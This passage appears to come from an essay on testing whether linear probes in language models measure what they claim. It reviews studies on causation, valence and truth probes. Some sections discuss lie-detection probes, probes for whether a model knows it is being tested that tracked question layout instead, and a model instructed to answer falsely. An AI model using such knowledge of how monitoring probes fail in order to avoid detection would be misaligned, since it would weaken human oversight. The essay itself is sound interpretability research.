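A probe passes if strange arguments don't shrink the gap between its classes or shift its scores. But it can pass for the wrong reason if the rest of the sentence reveals the label, or if the anomaly is too weak to affect even a probe that detects coherence.

For example, a cooling probe that detects only the word "chilled" will pass with every instrument. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* similarly reports that linear bias probes succeed trivially on counterfactual pairs because surface markers separate the two versions. The researcher should therefore test the cooling probe on verbs that weren't in its training data, such as "refrigerated" and "toasted", and on sentences with swapped verbs.

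An anomaly may be too weak because people hardly notice it, as with "snow", or because the context hides it, as in the story about Megan and the apple that Takmaz and colleagues used. A researcher can check an anomaly's strength by training a second probe, at the same layer and token, to separate ordinary sentences from strange ones. If this probe fails, the cooling probe's pass means little, because any linear probe would probably have passed there and the cooling probe might still respond to a stronger anomaly.

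### A causation probe and its control sentences

*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) studies two ways of describing causation. "Larry stopped the car" suggests that he used the brake, while "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests something less direct, such as throwing an obstacle in its path. In a 2003 study by Phillip Wolff, people chose the longer form for about 85% of indirect events and the shorter form for about 5%.

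DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, did not make this distinction in its answers. It labeled all 188 sentences "neutral" when the task was to judge whether each one implied that someone had acted in a normal or an unusual way. But linear probes on its activations separated the two forms with 100% accuracy in layers 4 to 11, which suggested that the model encoded the difference in meaning without using it.

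Butnaru and colleagues then tried control sentences such as "The chef wanted the butter to melt", along with versions using "watched", "allowed" and "expected". These have the same structure as "The chef caused the butter to melt" but don't suggest unusual causation. Probes distinguished them from "The chef melted the butter" with 87.5% to 97.5% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the original probes had mostly tracked syntactic complexity.

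This control is the reverse of an anomalous argument, because it keeps the suspected nuisance and removes the concept. It gives good reason to reject the original interpretation, which was already weak because every sentence in one class contained "caused" and an infinitive, and no sentence in the other did. Even perfect accuracy couldn't show that the probe detected anything more than this wording.

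However, the controls don't show what the probe did detect. The paper lists the results under a separate "control probe". If that was a new probe, its success shows only that the activations distinguish the control sentences from simple ones. To test the original probe, the researchers would need to run it on the control sentences. Even then, the control sentences differ from "The chef melted the butter" in causation as well as syntax, because wanting butter to melt doesn't cause it to melt. A probe for direct causation would therefore separate them too. At layer 4, accuracy for individual types of control was only 55.6%, and Butnaru and colleagues allow that early layers may carry some signal specific to causation.

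A crossed design would be more conclusive:

| | Direct means | Indirect means |
|---|---|---|
| Short form | Larry stopped the car by braking. | Larry stopped the car by blocking the road. |
| Long form | Larry caused the car to stop by braking. | Larry caused the car to stop by blocking the road. |

A syntax probe should group the sentences by row, and a probe for indirect causation should group them by column.

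As further evidence, Butnaru and colleagues compared whole activation vectors. In 29 of 30 sets, the "caused" sentence was closer to a description of direct causation than to one of indirect causation. But the similarities were all around 0.999, and comparing whole vectors can miss a difference along one direction.

### A valence direction rebuilt from nonwords

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, looked for a direction that represents valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. They wrote nine very short stories, eight about different emotions and one neutral, and had a language model paraphrase each one 50 times. For each story, they averaged the last token's activations in the next-to-last layer of Qwen3-4B. The valence direction is the one along which the nine averages vary most. It separated positive from negative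 film reviews with an AUROC of 0.832, although they used no labelled reviews to find it.

Radwan and colleagues then replaced all the content words in the nine stories with nonwords and rebuilt the direction. AUROC on the same reviews fell to about 0.52. They call this their most decisive control, because a direction based on syntax or a template should still have worked after the replacement.

It does rule out that kind of artefact. For example, all four stories about unpleasant emotions contain the word "you", but only one of the four about pleasant emotions does. The nonword stories keep such function words, so this difference alone can't explain the original result.

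But the nonwords removed the emotional content along with the coherence. AUROC should fall to chance whether the direction represents valence, coherence, topic or word familiarity, so the control can't separate valence from the other three. Coherence isn't an especially likely explanation, since all nine stories make sense, but other properties may vary with pleasantness.

Radwan and colleagues also used the same method to build directions for 20 concepts, including sarcasm, fear and urgency. On average, a direction had an AUROC of 0.97 on test stories for its own concept and 0.83 on stories for the others. They interpret the difference as evidence that each direction is specific to its concept. Yet 0.83 is high for concepts that are meant to be unrelated, and by Campbell and Fiske's standard it would count against the measure. The 0.83 is somewhat inflated, because Radwan and colleagues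 reversed a direction whenever that improved its score.

A researcher could separate valence from coherence by keeping the original direction unchanged and testing it on strange sentences. "The nurse comforted the child" and "The nurse insulted the child" make sense, while "The theorem comforted the puddle" and "The theorem insulted the puddle" do not. A valence direction should score "comforted" above "insulted" in both pairs, and a coherence direction should score both theorem sentences lower than the nurse sentences. A direction that responds only to pleasant words would also pass the valence test, so the researcher would need other tests to rule that out.

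### Is anomalous text a fair test?

Someone who builds a lie detector for chat conversations may object that failing on anomalous inputs doesn't matter, because the probe was trained on ordinary text and will run on ordinary text, and any classifier can fail on inputs unlike its training data. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge a version of this problem, since they trained their probes only on ordinary sentences.

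The objection is right if the claim is only about how well the probe performs in deployment. To show that a probe catches 95% of lies in customer-service chats, a researcher needs a representative sample of those chats. A probe that partly detects coherence could catch 95% of the lies as long as they remain less coherent than the true statements in those chats.

The stronger claim that the probe measures truth, or that the model represents truth along this direction, implies that the score would stay the same if coherence changed and truth did not. Ordinary text offers few chances to check that, and success on one kind of text is weak evidence for this claim. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared truthfulness probes trained on different tasks and found that most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. ("Orthogonal" is a strong word for that,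 since orthogonal directions have a similarity of 0.) Probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned. Each probe could still be a useful detector for its own task, but their directions can't all be the model's single truth direction.

This reply works only if the concept still has a definite value in the strange sentence and the model still encodes it. A failure on nonwords is therefore easier to excuse than a failure on familiar words. The point on the substitution scale where the failure begins also matters, because a cooling probe that already fails on "snow" has a problem within ordinary language.

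### Other ways to test or repair a probe

Researchers can also train a probe on data in which the concept and the nuisance vary independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The probes responded to the layout of benchmark questions instead, and became insensitive to it only when layout varied independently of the concept in the training data. The paper adds that the failure of the earlier probes doesn't show that the model lacks this awareness.

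Retraining is often the best way to get a better probe, but it doesn't show what the old one measured. The new probe may also have other advantages, such as more training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the probes trained on both allies and rivals had about twice as many examples as those trained only on allies, and no experiment equalised the numbers. Retraining can also create apparent differences between conditions. A single fixed probe had an AUROC of at least 0.875 with rivals on all 14 versions of the system prompt, while probes retrained for each version varied far more.

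A researcher who adds anomalous sentences to a probe's training data should hold out some kinds of anomaly for testing. For example, a probe trained on the "fire" and "yesterday" sentences can be tested on "a square circle". If the test includes only kinds of anomaly that were in the training data, a pass may show only that the probe has learned to handle those kinds.

In Klein's experiments, removing a nuisance direction from the activations made probes less sensitive to the nuisance with little loss of accuracy. But it is hard to remove all of the nuisance and nothing else. If the directions for cooling and coherence have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing the coherence direction shortens the cooling signal to √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 of its original length.

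Removing one direction may also leave most of the nuisance behind. When Radwan and colleagues removed their valence direction and trained a new sentiment probe on what remained, its AUROC fell only from 0.909 to 0.907, so other directions carried nearly all the same information. Models also appear to encode anomaly along several directions, so anomalous sentences are a useful test of whether the removal worked.

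A researcher can also change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's output changes. This tests whether the direction influences behaviour, but a contaminated direction can pass. For example, if u is the direction for truth and v is the direction for coherence, adding u + 0.8v to the activations moves them towards truth, and the model may respond to the u component. A direction can also classify well but have little influence on the output, like the direction of the mixed probe for the secret bit.

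### Passing does not show that the model uses the concept

A network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with up to 82.8% accuracy, almost the same as for networks trained on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the networks' pre-trained word vectors. Starting from random vectors instead lowered accuracy to 61–63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

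Ravichander and colleagues found the same thing in an artificial task, in which a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, but never in first position, so it was irrelevant to the task. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could still detect the "c" with 90.3% accuracy.

Testing a probe on anomalous sentences wouldn't reveal whether the network uses the property the probe detects. For example, "The theorem bought a lamp" is in the past tense, so a good tense probe should pass on it whether or not the network uses tense.

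Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a truth probe responds to with what affects a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and instructed it to judge them wrongly, answering only "True" or "False". The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Using a sparse autoencoder, they split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how well each aligned with the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" was to each feature. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

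They then switched off 16 features at a time:

| Features switched off | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for both alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest by the model's sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score over three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many of the model's answers. A feature's effect on the probe's score is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the model's answers.

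Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction did have an influence, though the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The problem was ranking features by alignment alone, which ignores how active they are. When Tiwari and colleagues switched off 16 shared features on a set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the model did not become more honest. The features affected the model's answers, but this doesn't show that the model was using them to represent truth. The main results come from one model and one layer, so the overlap between what a probe detects and what a model uses could be quite different in other models or layers.
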